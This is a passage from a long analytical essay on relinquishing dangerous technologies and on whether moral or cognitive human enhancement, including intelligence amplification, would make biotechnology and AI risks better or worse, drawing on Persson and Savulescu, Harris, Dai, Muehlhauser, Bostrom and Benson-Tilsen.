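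If something similar happened to nanotechnology, the absence of gray goo counts partly in Joy's favour. But assemblers may be too hard to build, and nobody can tell from the history which explanation is right. The public also does not always resist the most dangerous technology. Brown and Duguid's clearest example of such resistance in 2000 was the consumer boycott of genetically modified food, yet five years later the genome of the 1918 flu virus went online.

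Genetic engineering has advanced enough that doctors can now treat some inherited diseases by editing patients' genes. As far as anyone knows, nobody has released an engineered plague. Covid-19 killed millions of people, but scientists still dispute whether it began with an infected animal or a laboratory accident. The 1918 flu genome has been public for 21 years, but knowledge alone has not yet led to mass destruction, presumably because an attacker also needs skill, equipment and the wish to kill indiscriminately. This is weak evidence of safety, because even if the risk of an attack were 1 per cent a year, the chance of 21 years without one would be 81 per cent. Making a virus also gets easier as the tools improve.

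Joy's predictions about AI have held up best. Brown and Duguid thought computer scientists were about as far as ever from a machine with the language and common sense of a five-year-old, and More said AI seemed to move further away with every step forward. AI systems now converse fluently, write software and carry out long tasks with little help. Joy's date of 2030 looks reasonable for the intelligence, though not for the robot's body. Robots do not yet build copies of themselves and have not displaced humanity, but Joy expected that danger to come from machines more capable than people at almost everything, so its absence so far is little evidence either way.

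The clearest recent case of relinquishment is the decision by some scientists not to make mirror-image bacteria, a form of mirror life. According to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, prominent scientists published their warning in *Science* in December 2024, along with a 299-page technical report. They judged the technology to be at least a decade away at the time. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* adds that the scientists do not believe anyone is now trying to make mirror bacteria.

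Their reasons are close to Joy's. *Mirror Life* (2026), a report from the policy institute RAND, warns that once a viable mirror organism exists, the knowledge of how to reproduce and modify it could spread quickly and make containment impossible. The report calls for every capable group to refrain from creating one, now and in the future, not just until people become wiser. Like Joy, it relies on openness. Homeland Security Newswire's summary of the report, *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, lists monitoring, verification and cooperation with China among the recommendations, and describes secrecy as infeasible. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommends something close to Joy's oath, an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments by scientists and funders, which could prepare the way for government action.

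But the restriction is as narrow as Kurzweil could have wanted. Scientists could still make mirror-image molecules, which may lead to drugs that last longer in the body, and would give up only organisms that can reproduce. This commitment is much easier to keep than an oath against dangerous AI, because scientists know what they are promising not to make and lose little by promising it. The RAND researchers acknowledge that some may still go ahead if they reject the warnings or think they can control the risk. The temptation could also grow. BBC Science Focus reports that in March 2026 the United Nations' scientific advisory board found that the ability to develop mirror life was increasing, and that further progress could make it cheaper and accessible to more people.

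## Better morals or better minds first: Persson and Savulescu against Harris

Joy hoped that people would become more compassionate, and More wanted technology to make them less irrational and destructive. Anyone who wants to hold back dangerous technology until people are enhanced has to decide which improvement to wait for. Philosophers have argued about this since 2008, when Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu claimed in a paper on cognitive enhancement that cleverer people with the same motives would make the world more dangerous. The bioethicist John Harris replied that cleverer people are the best protection humanity has.

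### The argument of 2008

Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, quotes all five steps of the argument. Slightly shortened, they are:

1. It is much easier to cause great harm than to do an equal amount of good.
2. As science advances, small groups and even individuals become able to harm millions of people, for instance with nuclear or biological weapons. Cognitive enhancement would speed this up.
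3. In a population as large as the Earth's, some people are bound to want to cause such harm, unless humanity is extensively morally enhanced.
4. Moral enhancement on that scale is not possible now and probably won't be in the near future.
5. So scientific progress is in one respect for the worse, and cognitive enhancement adds to the badness, until people find and apply effective moral enhancement.

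For the second step, *The Duty to be Morally Enhanced* (Persson and Savulescu, 2017) gives the example of Australian scientists who accidentally made a strain of mousepox that killed almost every infected mouse. The scientists published their work, and terrorists might try the same thing with smallpox, a related virus that kills about 30 per cent of the people it infects.

The third step is that the enhancement would have to reach nearly everyone. If one person in a million would use such a weapon, a population of 8 billion would include 8,000 such people, and a treatment that worked on 99 per cent of them would still leave 80.

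Persson and Savulescu call the worst outcome Ultimate Harm, which means making worthwhile life on this planet impossible forever. This is narrower than an existential catastrophe, because a plague that killed every human but left other animals living good lives would not strictly count as Ultimate Harm. They think a superpower could already cause Ultimate Harm with its nuclear weapons. This is probably exaggerated, since animals in the deep sea would be very hard to kill, but the argument is almost as strong when applied to human extinction.

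Persson and Savulescu blame a moral psychology that evolved for small groups with simple tools. It leads people to care most about relatives and those they meet often, and to worry less about distant events than near ones. Their sympathy barely grows with the number of victims. They also feel responsible for damage only in proportion to what they personally cause. When many people wear out a lawn by walking across it, each feels almost blameless, and Persson and Savulescu think people feel much the same about climate change.

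This account explains the neglect of climate change better than it explains mass murder. Nearly everyone has these limits, but very few people want to kill large numbers of strangers. A treatment that made ordinary voters care about the next century might have no effect on a terrorist.

### Is it easier to harm than to help?

Harris argued mainly against the first step. Persson and Savulescu had written that a gunman killed 32 people at Virginia Tech in 2007 within a couple of minutes, and that it is almost never possible to save 32 lives so fast. Harris called this absurd. In December 2009 a passenger, Jasper Schuringa, jumped on a man trying to set off a bomb on a flight to Detroit, and probably saved all 290 people on board.

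Persson and Savulescu answered that Schuringa could save those people only because somebody else had put them in danger. Most drivers could kill several people on any day by driving into a crowd, but few ever get the chance to save as many. They accept that people in rich countries can save lives by giving to charity, perhaps 1,350 over a lifetime, but say this is possible only because the world is so unequal and others have already built good aid agencies.

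The aircraft case shows that a rescue can be as quick as a massacre, but not that people get as many chances to rescue as to kill, which is the point of the car example. But the car example is less frightening than Persson and Savulescu intend, because millions of people drive past crowds every day and almost none of them attack. The law, habit and ordinary decency restrain nearly all drivers, though that would not be enough if one bad driver could kill a million people.

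The smallpox programme is a better test because both sides of the comparison are large. Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century before the World Health Organization's campaign of 1967 to 1977 ended it. That is about 3.9 million deaths a year. At that rate, eradication would have saved some 190 million lives by 2026, and the total keeps growing. Harris is right that the good from a permanent cure can equal the harm from a terrible plague.

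But the campaign to eradicate smallpox had to reach every country, including the worst governed, and it depended on a vaccine that took medical research to develop. Persson and Savulescu point out that colonists spread smallpox with infected blankets without any such research. They think that a few people releasing a modified virus in the world's major airports could kill as many people as the campaign saved, and much faster. The example therefore supports them on the point that matters, which is that killing so many people requires fewer people to cooperate than saving them does.

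Harris could fairly reply that protection also improves. In 2011 Persson and Savulescu cited Ebola as a disease that is hard to block, because the experimental vaccine at the time worked in monkeys only if given within 30 minutes of exposure. In 2019 regulators approved an effective vaccine against the most common deadly species of the virus.

Persson and Savulescu also argue that the asymmetry exists because there are far more ways to damage a working system than to improve it, so a random change usually does harm. A human life is like a house of cards, which falls if anyone removes a single card. The argument is sound, and it applies to power grids and ecosystems as well as to bodies.

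Persson and Savulescu also use the house of cards to argue, much less convincingly, that a killer takes away the victim's whole future, whereas a rescuer can't claim credit for all of it because it also depends on countless other conditions. Yet they define a benefit as making people better off than they would otherwise have been. By that definition, if a rescued swimmer lives another 40 years, the rescuer has made a difference of 40 years, as much as someone who kills a person with 40 years left. Who deserves credit for a rescue also doesn't affect how likely a catastrophe is.

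Harris's last example is a madman with a doomsday machine, whom a good person can stop just as quickly by killing him first. Persson and Savulescu reply that another madman may come along tomorrow. Defenders have to stop every attempt, because the destruction would be permanent. If they had a 99 per cent chance of stopping each attempt, their chance of stopping 100 in a row would be only about 37 per cent (0.99^100). The argument rests on this asymmetry, which holds whether or not harming is easier in everyday life.

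### Harris's case for better minds

Harris doubted that wickedness was the main danger. The astronomer Martin Rees had warned that foolish people could now do harm worldwide, and Harris added that asteroids, new diseases and accidents like Chernobyl have nothing to do with bad motives. Better scientists might protect people against all of these. Persson and Savulescu replied that they had called moral enhancement necessary, not sufficient. That is fair, but it means that even perfect moral enhancement would leave much of the risk in place.

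Harris also argued that moral enhancement is largely cognitive. Racists usually hold false beliefs about other groups, which education can correct, and he credited education, law and public disapproval with a dramatic fall in racism over the previous hundred years. Persson and Savulescu agreed that education helps but thought it often does not remove the underlying hostility, citing the massacres in Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia in the 1990s. They added that people often know what is right and fail to do it, and that knowing more would not obviously help them.

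The long-run record of deaths in war favours Harris more than Persson and Savulescu admit. They quote the psychologist Steven Pinker's estimate that if twentieth-century wars had killed the same share of the population as wars in a typical tribal society, 2 billion people would have died, not 100 million. People achieved this reduction without biological treatment. Persson and Savulescu answer that weapons are now so powerful that a single outbreak of violence could be catastrophic, so even a twentyfold improvement may be too small.

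Harris's third worry was precision, which he called a "baby and bathwater" problem. Someone who felt no strong aversion to a torturer would be a worse person, so a drug that dulled hostility in general might remove good reactions along with bad ones. Persson and Savulescu want a sense of justice to keep anger in proportion and aim it at people who deserve it. They admit that the techniques carry risks and add that cognitive enhancement does too. Their reply answers the charge of inconsistency, but it doesn't explain how a drug could reduce hostility toward strangers without also reducing it toward torturers.

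Finally, Harris valued the freedom to do wrong. He took from Milton's *Paradise Lost* the idea that God made people able to stand but free to fall, and argued that there is no virtue in doing what one must. Persson and Savulescu replied with a dilemma. If people can be free even when causes determine their choices, then someone made kind by a drug is as free as someone who is kind by nature. If freedom requires that nothing fully determines a choice, then no drug can fully determine it either. The second half of the reply doesn't follow, because a strong enough drug might fully determine a choice that would otherwise have been free.

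In *Better Living Through Chemistry*, Sparrow thinks the real threat to freedom is political. A slave whose kind master never interferes is still not free, because the master could interfere at any time. A teacher gives reasons that a pupil can learn to dispute, whereas a doctor who changes someone's motives with a drug gives none. This is a strong objection to imposed treatment but, as Sparrow accepts, it hardly applies to people who choose the treatment for themselves.

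### Should cognitive enhancement wait?

Harris believed that Persson and Savulescu wanted to put cognitive enhancement on hold until moral enhancement was perfect. He thought people would die every day as a result, because enhanced researchers might have found cures sooner.

Persson and Savulescu deny that they ever recommended this, since moral enhancement may depend on the science that cognitive enhancement would speed up. They had also explicitly left open whether faster science was worse overall. They later went further and suggested that technological progress has been bad on balance since people gained the means to cause Ultimate Harm, about half a century earlier, and will remain so until people can handle those means responsibly. They still want both kinds of enhancement, with some of the research aimed at improving morals.

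Harris's reading was understandable. Fenton, in *The perils of failing to enhance*, quotes the 2008 paper's claim that it will be bad for us if scientific knowledge keeps growing by traditional means, and even worse if enhancement speeds up that growth. She finds it hard not to conclude that science should slow down until people understand moral enhancement better. But she also sees a dilemma, because more research could give bad people better weapons, while without it nobody will discover a means of moral enhancement.

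Fenton objected to the way Persson and Savulescu weighed the risks. They had compared scientific progress to a lottery with a 1 per cent chance of losing everything and a 2 per cent chance of a small gain, and said it would be almost crazy to enter. Fenton replied that the gain is small only for people who are already comfortable, and that it could be enormous for someone with a serious disease or a failing harvest. She added that without enhanced scientists humanity would almost certainly fail to solve climate change. That was probably too pessimistic about ordinary science, since engineers have made solar power far cheaper since 2010.

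Persson and Savulescu do not support relinquishment either. They see almost no chance of undoing humanity's destructive power, and they think billions of people need advanced and improving technology to live decently without exhausting the planet. Their argument gives a reason to fear progress before moral enhancement, but they use it to call for more research.

### Can anyone enhance one without the other?

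The dilemma would be less serious if making people cleverer also made them better. In *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, Carter and Gordon imagine Derek, who has memorised a vast number of sports statistics but can't hold a conversation or make everyday decisions. His mind is not flourishing, because he lacks wisdom. Most philosophers who write about wisdom think that a wise person can't be wicked, so making Derek wiser would also make him morally better. Moral improvement would also improve people's thinking, because compassion and gratitude involve judgements, such as that someone is suffering undeservedly or has done one a favour.

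This is a good point about what people should want from enhancement, but it does little to make them safer. A drug company can sell a memory pill without aiming at wisdom, and a chemist who takes it may remember more about nerve agents. Carter and Gordon don't claim that every cognitive improvement makes people more moral. They advise against sorting enhancements into cognitive and moral, and suggest asking whether each one would lead people to treat each other better or raise the risk that someone builds or uses a destructive technology. Regulators could use that test even if philosophers never agree on the definitions.

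Gordon and Ragonese keep the distinction but propose a different order. Governments would first allow strong cognitive enhancement only for researchers working on moral enhancement, after psychological screening to exclude anyone dangerous. Once those researchers had produced a safe and effective moral enhancement, anyone could have it. Both kinds of enhancement would be voluntary, but people who wanted cognitive enhancement would have to accept moral enhancement first.

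The first stage is sensible because a few hundred screened scientists are much less likely to include a mass murderer than the general population is. The second depends on controlling the supply of enhancements. Gordon and Ragonese admit that the enhancements might leak out, but consider this a smaller risk than never developing moral enhancement. If the cognitive enhancement were a pill, other countries and illegal laboratories could copy it, and the people with the worst motives would be the most eager to take it without the moral treatment. A long course of brain surgery would be easier to restrict.

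### Who would design and impose the cure?

Russell joked in 1924 that physiologists who could make rulers benevolent would have to inject themselves first. Andersson raises a similar circularity objection in the modern debate, arguing in *Moral Enhancement Won't Work For The Very Reason It Is Claimed To* that if people are too morally deficient to deal with their problems, the institutions they create to enhance everyone will be deficient too. If people are good enough to run an enhancement programme well, they may not need it.

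Sparrow makes the objection more concrete. A drug that could reliably change motives would be useful to a dictator who wanted obedient subjects, and making people docile is probably easier than making them just. A country would need strong democratic institutions and well-educated citizens before it could safely trust its government with such a drug, and with those it could probably deal with climate change and weapons without the drug. Sparrow thinks these problems come mostly from inequality and bad incentives, and that changing the incentives would do more good than changing brains.

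Persson and Savulescu call this the bootstrapping problem and accept that misuse cannot be ruled out. They reply that doing nothing is also dangerous, and they expect the programme to become safer as the people running it become morally better. That could happen, but a programme that began by making people obedient could just as easily get worse, because its subjects would be less likely to object.

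Owen Schaefer gave a better reply in the comments under Andersson's post. People may make good moral decisions most of the time and still occasionally fail catastrophically. If so, they can use their usually reliable judgement to design safeguards against those failures, as they do when they pass criminal laws. Moral education is circular in the same way, since imperfect parents bring up children, but few people think this makes it pointless.

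Schaefer's reply works well if the danger comes from a few malicious people, because the decent majority can design the treatment. But malicious people won't volunteer for it, which is why Persson and Savulescu wrote in 2008 that safe and effective moral enhancement should be compulsory, like education or fluoride in the water. According to Gibson's *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement* (2020), they have since moved away from this position, though in 2017 they still thought that imposing it without consent, particularly on children, could sometimes be justified. If the danger instead comes from short-sightedness that almost everyone shares, there is no wiser majority to design the treatment.

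Gibson suggests that compulsion might be unnecessary: bad behaviour spreads partly by imitation, as a disease spreads by infection, so enhancing enough volunteers might protect everyone else. In the simplest model of an epidemic, if each case leads to three more, the disease dies out once two-thirds of people are immune (1 − 1/3). This approach might work for corruption or street violence. It is much less reassuring for Ultimate Harm, because one person could cause it without having picked up the behaviour from anyone else.

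### Does any treatment work?

All of this assumes that moral enhancement is possible. Persson and Savulescu think it is, because altruism and the sense of justice have a biological basis. They cite similarities between identical twins and evidence that women are on average more empathetic and less violent than men. They suggest making men more like women in these respects. The difference between the sexes is weak evidence, since parents also bring up boys and girls differently. The twin studies are better evidence, but a trait can be partly inherited even if no drug can strengthen it.

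The best-known candidate is oxytocin, a hormone that people can take as a nasal spray. Experiments linked it to trust and generosity, but Persson and Savulescu report that people who had taken it were more willing to sacrifice one person to save a group if that person was of a different race from their own. A treatment that strengthens loyalty to one's own group could make wars more likely.

Other drugs have produced results that are hard to interpret. Carter and Gordon cite experiments in which propranolol, a drug for high blood pressure, reduced unconscious racial bias and also made people less utilitarian in their moral judgements. Whether the second effect is an improvement depends on whether utilitarianism is true. Andersson notes that when serotonin drugs change how people respond to unfair offers, the cause might be a stronger sense of justice or just irritability.

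Persson and Savulescu's clearest practical example is hormonal castration, which lowers the sex drive of paedophiles and with it the risk that they will abuse children. It weakens one dangerous desire in a small group of people, who also lose sexual enjoyment, and it doesn't make them more altruistic.

Specker, Focquaert and colleagues (2014), in *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, reviewed the arguments in 85 publications and concluded that many of the writers overestimated what was scientifically feasible. They found little discussion of safety and side effects. They recommended that philosophers stop speculating about enhancing all of humanity and concentrate on treatments for people with specific moral disorders. Persson and Savulescu themselves wrote in 2017 that the research was at an early stage and might never produce a safe and effective method. Gordon and Ragonese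 were more encouraged by drug research in 2022, but they too wrote that science could not yet provide moral enhancement adequate to the dangers.

Even a promising drug would be very hard to test for its most important purpose, preventing mass killing. If one person in a million would commit mass murder with the right weapon, a trial with 10,000 volunteers would have about a 1 per cent chance of including any such person. Researchers would have to rely on questionnaires and laboratory games, and hope that the results carried over to terrorists and to leaders in a crisis. Harris expected a long wait for the treatment, a longer one for everyone to receive it, and a still longer one to find out whether it had worked. A ban on dangerous technology that lasted until then would have no foreseeable end.

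## Whether smarter people would make the world safer

A ban that lasted until people were more intelligent would have a measurable end, unlike one that lasted until they were more moral. But such a ban makes sense only if more intelligent people would make the world safer. Persson and Savulescu feared that smarter people would invent weapons faster, while Harris expected them to invent better protection. The same disagreement arises in the debate about AI, because a gifted researcher can work on making AI more powerful or on making it safe.

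The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge compared two routes to superhuman intelligence in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). Engineers could build intelligent machines or amplify human intelligence with better interfaces, networks and eventually direct links to the brain. Vinge thought amplification was probably much easier, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems. He guessed that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could already get full marks on any written intelligence test.

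Vinge had hoped to show that this route was also clearly safer, but admitted that he had failed. One of his reviewers pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that humans evolved to treat competition as deadly, so a machine designed from scratch might be kinder than an amplified person. He thought, as More did seven years later, that a ban would only ensure that somebody else got there first.

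Most of Vinge's proposals relied on computers, and he expected progress in intelligence amplification and progress in AI to help each other. Anyone who wants to ban AI while enhancing people therefore needs a form of enhancement that doesn't also advance AI, and later writers mostly looked to biology for one.

### How clever the builders need to be

In *Some Thoughts on Singularity Strategies* (2011), the computer engineer Wei Dai argued that there must be some level of intelligence below which people have almost no chance of building a safe superintelligence. Humans seem at best just barely intelligent enough to build a dangerous one. Building a safe one is surely at least as hard, and it would be a surprising coincidence if both tasks required the same level of intelligence. So people today may be able to build a superintelligence that kills them without being able to build a safe one.

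Dai suggested producing many more people as able as von Neumann, by cloning or by embryo selection (choosing embryos by their genes). Meanwhile, people would try to delay all significant AI work until these children had grown up and become researchers. This proposal, a form of conditional relinquishment for AI, came 14 years before Yudkowsky and Soares published their book.

Yudkowsky disagreed at the time. In an earlier essay, which Dai quoted in the comments under the post, he compared building AI to building a 747 and enhancing people to inflating a bird. He argued that if AI was easier, waiting for enhancement could be fatal, but said he might change jobs if someone found a way to enhance people that was easier and safer than AI and powerful enough to matter. Dai replied that safe AI might be much harder than either dangerous AI or enhancement. In that case, people trying to build safe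 AI would draw resources away from enhancement, and their ideas would leak to less careful builders.

Dai also assumed that the risk of building a dangerous AI by accident rises and then falls as the builders become more intelligent. People of low ability can't build one at all, and people of very high ability would know how to avoid it, so the risk is greatest somewhere in between. If humans are only just able to build a dangerous AI, they may still be below that peak, where a small enhancement would make an accident more likely. Only a large enhancement would take them past it, so Dai's argument supports strong cognitive enhancement but is a reason to be wary of modest improvements.

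Some of Dai's readers doubted that intelligence sets such firm limits. They argued that researchers also rely on accumulated knowledge, so a problem people can't solve today might be manageable for equally intelligent people in 200 years. Dai answered that only the next century or so matters, because enhancement will probably have arrived by then anyway.

How much smarter people would help also depends on what kind of problem alignment is. Newton's physics probably required a rarer mind than rocketry did, but rocketry took far more people and hours. A few extraordinary people could solve alignment if it resembles Newton's problem, but if it is more like rocketry, society may need time and thousands of good engineers instead.

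Others asked why enhanced people would choose to work on safety, when they would be as tempted by money and rivalry as everyone else. Dai expected them to see the danger more clearly. He also thought safety work would seem easier to them, so they would be less inclined to skip it. That is plausible, but von Neumann is not an encouraging example. He helped design the bomb that destroyed Nagasaki, and later favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it could build up its arsenal.

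### Muehlhauser's doubts

Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky had co-founded, reviewed the main considerations in 2013 and was less hopeful than Dai. He started with the possibility that building safe AI requires a large team of people with IQs above 200, while people with IQs between 130 and 170 could build dangerous AI with a few more decades, plenty of computing power and a lot of trial and error. In that case, enhancement would be essential.

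Muehlhauser doubted that smarter people would make the world safer. He thought people with IQs of 130 to 170 could work out how to build safe AI in 50 to 150 years, provided they worked on the right problems and weren't racing against people building the easier, dangerous kind. If they failed, he would blame a lack of rationality and philosophical skill rather than IQ.

Muehlhauser thought enhancement would still help if it made people more rational, but he was not confident that rationality keeps rising with IQ above about 140. He cited the psychologist Keith Stanovich's research on how the two diverge. He also knew too many people with very high IQs who would count it as a success if an AI simply maximised complexity. The one hopeful sign he mentioned was that atheism seems to keep rising with IQ above 140. When a commenter couldn't find this in the study he had linked to, Muehlhauser explained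 that the study only showed eminent scientists to be more atheistic than ordinary ones, and that he had other reasons for thinking eminent scientists have higher IQs.

Safety researchers could avoid some of the danger by keeping an enhancement technique secret and using it only on themselves. Muehlhauser thought this would be extremely hard. He could imagine it working if the technique had a serious drawback, such as a 10 per cent chance of causing cancer, because then only the most dedicated people would want it.

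Otherwise a powerful enhancement would spread and speed up the economy and science in general, including AI. Muehlhauser gave this more weight than any other consideration except the possible shortage of philosophical skill. He leaned, with regret, towards thinking that a world with slower growth has a better chance of building safe AI. *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive Sum Project*, a paper on the website of the Center on Long-Term Risk, also lists cognitive enhancement, education and faster technology among the things that could be good or bad on balance.

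### Insight against trial and error

Bostrom was more optimistic in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He began by imagining a device that speeds up everything equally. It would make no difference, because events would still happen in the same order. Enhancement therefore matters only if it speeds up some things more than others.

Bostrom distinguished two kinds of risk. A state risk builds up for as long as the world stays in a certain condition. For example, the risk of nuclear war builds up while countries remain rivals. A step risk comes from a single transition, like crossing a minefield, where going twice as fast doesn't halve the danger. If creating superintelligence is a step risk, how well people have prepared for it matters most.

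People could prepare for a dangerous technology by taking more time or by becoming more intelligent, and Bostrom thought the better choice depends on the problem. Suppose a future weapon will give every later war a one-in-ten chance of causing an existential catastrophe. People would have to learn to live in peace before the weapon arrived, which might take generations of experience. Enhancement would do harm here, because it would bring the weapon sooner without helping people learn much faster.

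Bostrom argued that controlling a superintelligence requires foresight and theory, because nobody can practise on one beforehand. Researchers can make a lot of progress on AI itself by experiment, and extra time makes up for a lack of talent more easily in experimental work than in theory. So enhancement should speed up safety research more than it speeds up AI. More intelligent people are also more likely to see why safety research is necessary. Bostrom tentatively concluded that enhancement is desirable, at least with regard to the risk from superintelligence.

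He also argued that faster computers reduce the skill people need to build an AI. According to the summary in *Superintelligence 27*, an online reading group's guide to this part of the book, they also make brute-force methods more likely, which probably increases the danger. A company with mediocre researchers can therefore make up for some of its lack of talent by buying faster computers.

AI has since advanced much as Bostrom expected, with enormous computers and many experiments. His claim about safety is more doubtful, because much alignment research now consists of experiments on existing AI systems. If the lessons apply to superintelligence, safety also depends on computing power and trial and error, and enhancement would favour safety less than Bostrom thought. Otherwise, this research doesn't weaken his argument.

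### Benson-Tilsen's case for enhancement

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on human intelligence amplification (HIA) and writes online as tsvibt, set out both sides in two essays in 2025. Several people had asked him whether he was just helping to create more people who would build dangerous AI. The first essay, *HIA and X-risk part 1*, makes the case for enhancement.

He argues that few of the possible outcomes are good, so reaching one takes more understanding than causing harm. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do next. It is easier to make a pile of nuclear material melt down than to get usable energy from it. Building an AI that wreaks havoc likewise takes less understanding than building one that benefits humanity. More intelligence brings more understanding, so he expects it to help people do good more than it helps them do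 harm.

Persson and Savulescu also began with the idea that harm is easier than help, but they concluded that more intelligence would be dangerous. Which conclusion is right depends on whether people can already cause the harm. If they can, extra intelligence adds little to the danger and may add a lot to the protection. If they can't, extra intelligence will probably let them cause the harm before it lets them prevent it, because causing it is easier. Nobody has built a superintelligence yet, so Persson and Savulescu's conclusion is the more worrying one for AI.

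Benson-Tilsen also thinks that people get only one attempt at a safe superintelligence, because a failure would kill everyone. People who only want a powerful AI can learn from many failures, but safety researchers would have to get the theory right in advance, and intelligence helps most with that kind of work. But if weaker systems go wrong in similar ways to stronger ones, safety researchers can learn from failures too.

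Enhancement might also weaken the motive for building advanced AI. Supporters of advanced AI expect it to cure diseases, lengthen lives and make goods cheaper. Benson-Tilsen argues that if millions of human geniuses were already doing these things, people would have less reason to risk building it. A richer society could also afford to monitor AI research more closely and treat gifted children better. He suspects that bullying and stifling schools drive some of those children towards AI, though he doesn't know whether it is 4 per cent of them or 40 per cent.

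This argument works only if many geniuses arrive before the AI does. Even then, companies would want machines that cost less than geniuses, and governments would want an advantage over their rivals.

More intelligent leaders of AI companies might stop voluntarily, because most of them don't want to die either. Benson-Tilsen compares them to people who understand exponential growth well enough to fear a pandemic after the first thousand cases. He accepts that clever people can deceive themselves, but thinks this becomes harder as a danger becomes more concrete to them. AI researchers can now dismiss critics who know less about the subject, but they would find it much harder to dismiss a large group of obviously more intelligent and better-informed people who almost all told them to stop.

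### The case against

In the second essay, *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen deliberately looks for reasons why enhancement might make things worse. He says he doesn't believe many of them as stated, although some give him pause. He considers a gain of 30 or 50 IQ points, available to everyone, because he thinks restricting it to good people would be largely infeasible and ethically fraught.

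He separates "Red" AI research, which scales up proven ideas in big, expensive training runs, from "Blue" research, which looks for new ideas. Blue research is limited mainly by how difficult the ideas are, so greater intelligence would help it most directly. Very intelligent people may also be drawn to it because it is technical, ambitious and full of puzzles. A theorist may need only an ordinary computer, so enhancement could speed up the research that governments would find hardest to stop.

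Red research needs fewer new ideas, but it has money and prestige. Companies could recruit enhanced people as soon as they finished their education. Benson-Tilsen notes that people still go into this work despite many warnings about the danger. Companies could also spend heavily on lobbying against regulation.

The danger could increase before any enhanced people start work. AI developers might hurry to finish before more capable people replaced or stopped them. A government might pursue AI more urgently to avoid falling behind if it saw a rival enhancing its population and refusing to share the technology.

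Regulation would probably gain much less. Campaigners already know how to explain the danger, but explaining it to millions of people takes a lot of work. Politicians then need time to understand it and negotiate, and most of them are already adults who won't receive much enhancement. Benson-Tilsen thinks control could fail quite suddenly once AI researchers become able to evade it, which he compares to tax evasion and media piracy.

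He also gives reasons why, contrary to Bostrom's view, smarter people might help alignment less than AI development. Developers can try many ideas in parallel, see quickly which ones work, and combine them. Alignment researchers often make progress by learning why a whole class of solutions fails, and newcomers have to understand those failures before they can usefully look elsewhere, so adding people helps less. Alignment work also takes patience, humility and the ability to find flaws in one's own ideas, which may not rise much with IQ.

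Benson-Tilsen suggests that alignment benefits mainly from adding extremely intelligent people, while AI development also benefits from adding people who are quite intelligent. Like Dai's inverted U, this implies that a modest enhancement could be worse than none.

His broadest worry is that enhancement would make people more capable without making them wiser. A three-year-old with an adult's strength would be a disaster unless the child also had an adult's self-control. Scientists would be most likely to raise IQ because it is fairly easy to measure, but it is only moderately correlated with wisdom.

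One commenter thought there was already evidence on whether smarter people would make the world safer. They estimated that 11 million people have an IQ above 145, yet almost none of them are trying to reduce the risk from AI. Another replied that this figure assumes a world average of 100, which is too high. With an average of 90, it falls to about 1 million. On either estimate, intelligence alone is not enough to make people work on the problem, but it may still make them more likely to. Testing this would mean comparing these people with everyone else, and the few who do work on AI risk are probably much more intelligent than average.

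In the first essay, Benson-Tilsen gives a general reply to such objections: if society directs its cleverest people into dangerous work, that is a serious problem in its own right, and solving it will also take brainpower. This is reasonable over a century, but less comforting if the first generation of enhanced people go straight into AI companies and spend their careers there.

### Would less intelligence be safer?

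Benson-Tilsen's shortest argument for enhancement is that making people less intelligent would not reduce existential risk, and the present level of intelligence is unlikely to be the best possible, so making people more intelligent would probably reduce the risk.

This applies the reversal test, which Bostrom and Ord (2006) proposed in *The Reversal Test* to detect status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are. In one experiment they describe, researchers randomly gave students either a mug or a chocolate bar, then let them swap. About 90 per cent kept what they had, although one would have expected about half to prefer the other gift.

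The test applies when someone objects to changing a quantity in one direction. If they also object to the opposite change, they are claiming that the quantity is at a local optimum, where a small change either way makes things worse. Usually only a few of a quantity's possible values are local optima, so they should explain why the present value is one. If they can't, they are probably biased.

There is sometimes a good reason to keep things as they are. Evolution has probably made the human heart about the right size for the body. The United States may be right to keep its old units of measurement, even if the metric system is better, because switching would cost so much. Bostrom and Ord didn't think such reasons applied to intelligence, because humans no longer live in the conditions in which they evolved, and because schools would have to adjust only once, while the benefits of enhancement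 would be permanent.

Bostrom and Ord also proposed a stronger version, the double reversal test. Suppose a poison in the water supply causes mild brain damage, and people take a permanent gene therapy that exactly makes up for it. Years later the poison starts to disappear, so everyone is about to become more intelligent than they were originally. It would be absurd to add more poison to prevent this. Bostrom and Ord conclude that it would have been good to enhance people even without the poison.

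These are good arguments against people who worry that greater intelligence would leave everyone bored, but they are weaker during a race to build AI. An opponent of enhancement could deny Benson-Tilsen's first step and say that less intelligence would be safer. Muehlhauser's preference for slower growth lends some support to that view, as does Dai's inverted U if humans are on its rising side or near the top. Nobody proposes making people less intelligent, but someone who thinks it would reduce the risk has passed the reversal test.

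The world could also become more dangerous whether people became more or less intelligent. If people became less intelligent, companies could still improve AI by buying bigger computers, while alignment researchers would lose the insight they depend on. If people became more intelligent, they might first come up with many new ideas for AI, and rivals might rush to finish while regulators worked at their old pace. Benson-Tilsen's second essay adds that institutions have adapted to the world as it is, so a rapid change would weaken whatever ability they have to control dangerous technology.

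Bostrom and Ord would call this a transition cost and reply that the benefits last much longer. But the benefits last only if people survive the transition. Bostrom and Ord concede in a footnote that their test is less decisive for very large changes, and an increase of 30 to 50 IQ points is very large. The philosopher Steve Clarke argues in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* (2016) that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than they thought.

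The test still rules out careless objections. The complaint that clever people build dangerous things is not enough on its own, because it applies equally to good schools. An opponent of enhancement has to explain why enhancement would speed up dangerous technologies more than protection against them.

### When the order of arrival changes

Suppose, using invented figures, that at today's pace dangerous AI is 20 years away and protection against it is 30 years away. Enhancement then makes people think three times as fast. Work that is all thinking would go three times as fast. Work that is half thinking and half waiting for experiments or negotiations would go only 1.5 times as fast, because the waiting would take as long as before (1 ÷ (1/2 + 1/6)).

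| Effect of enhancement | Dangerous AI arrives after | Protection arrives after | Which comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 years | 30 years | Danger |
| Both go 3 times as fast | 6.7 years | 10 years | Danger |
| Danger goes 1.5 times as fast, protection 3 times | 13.3 years | 10 years | Protection |
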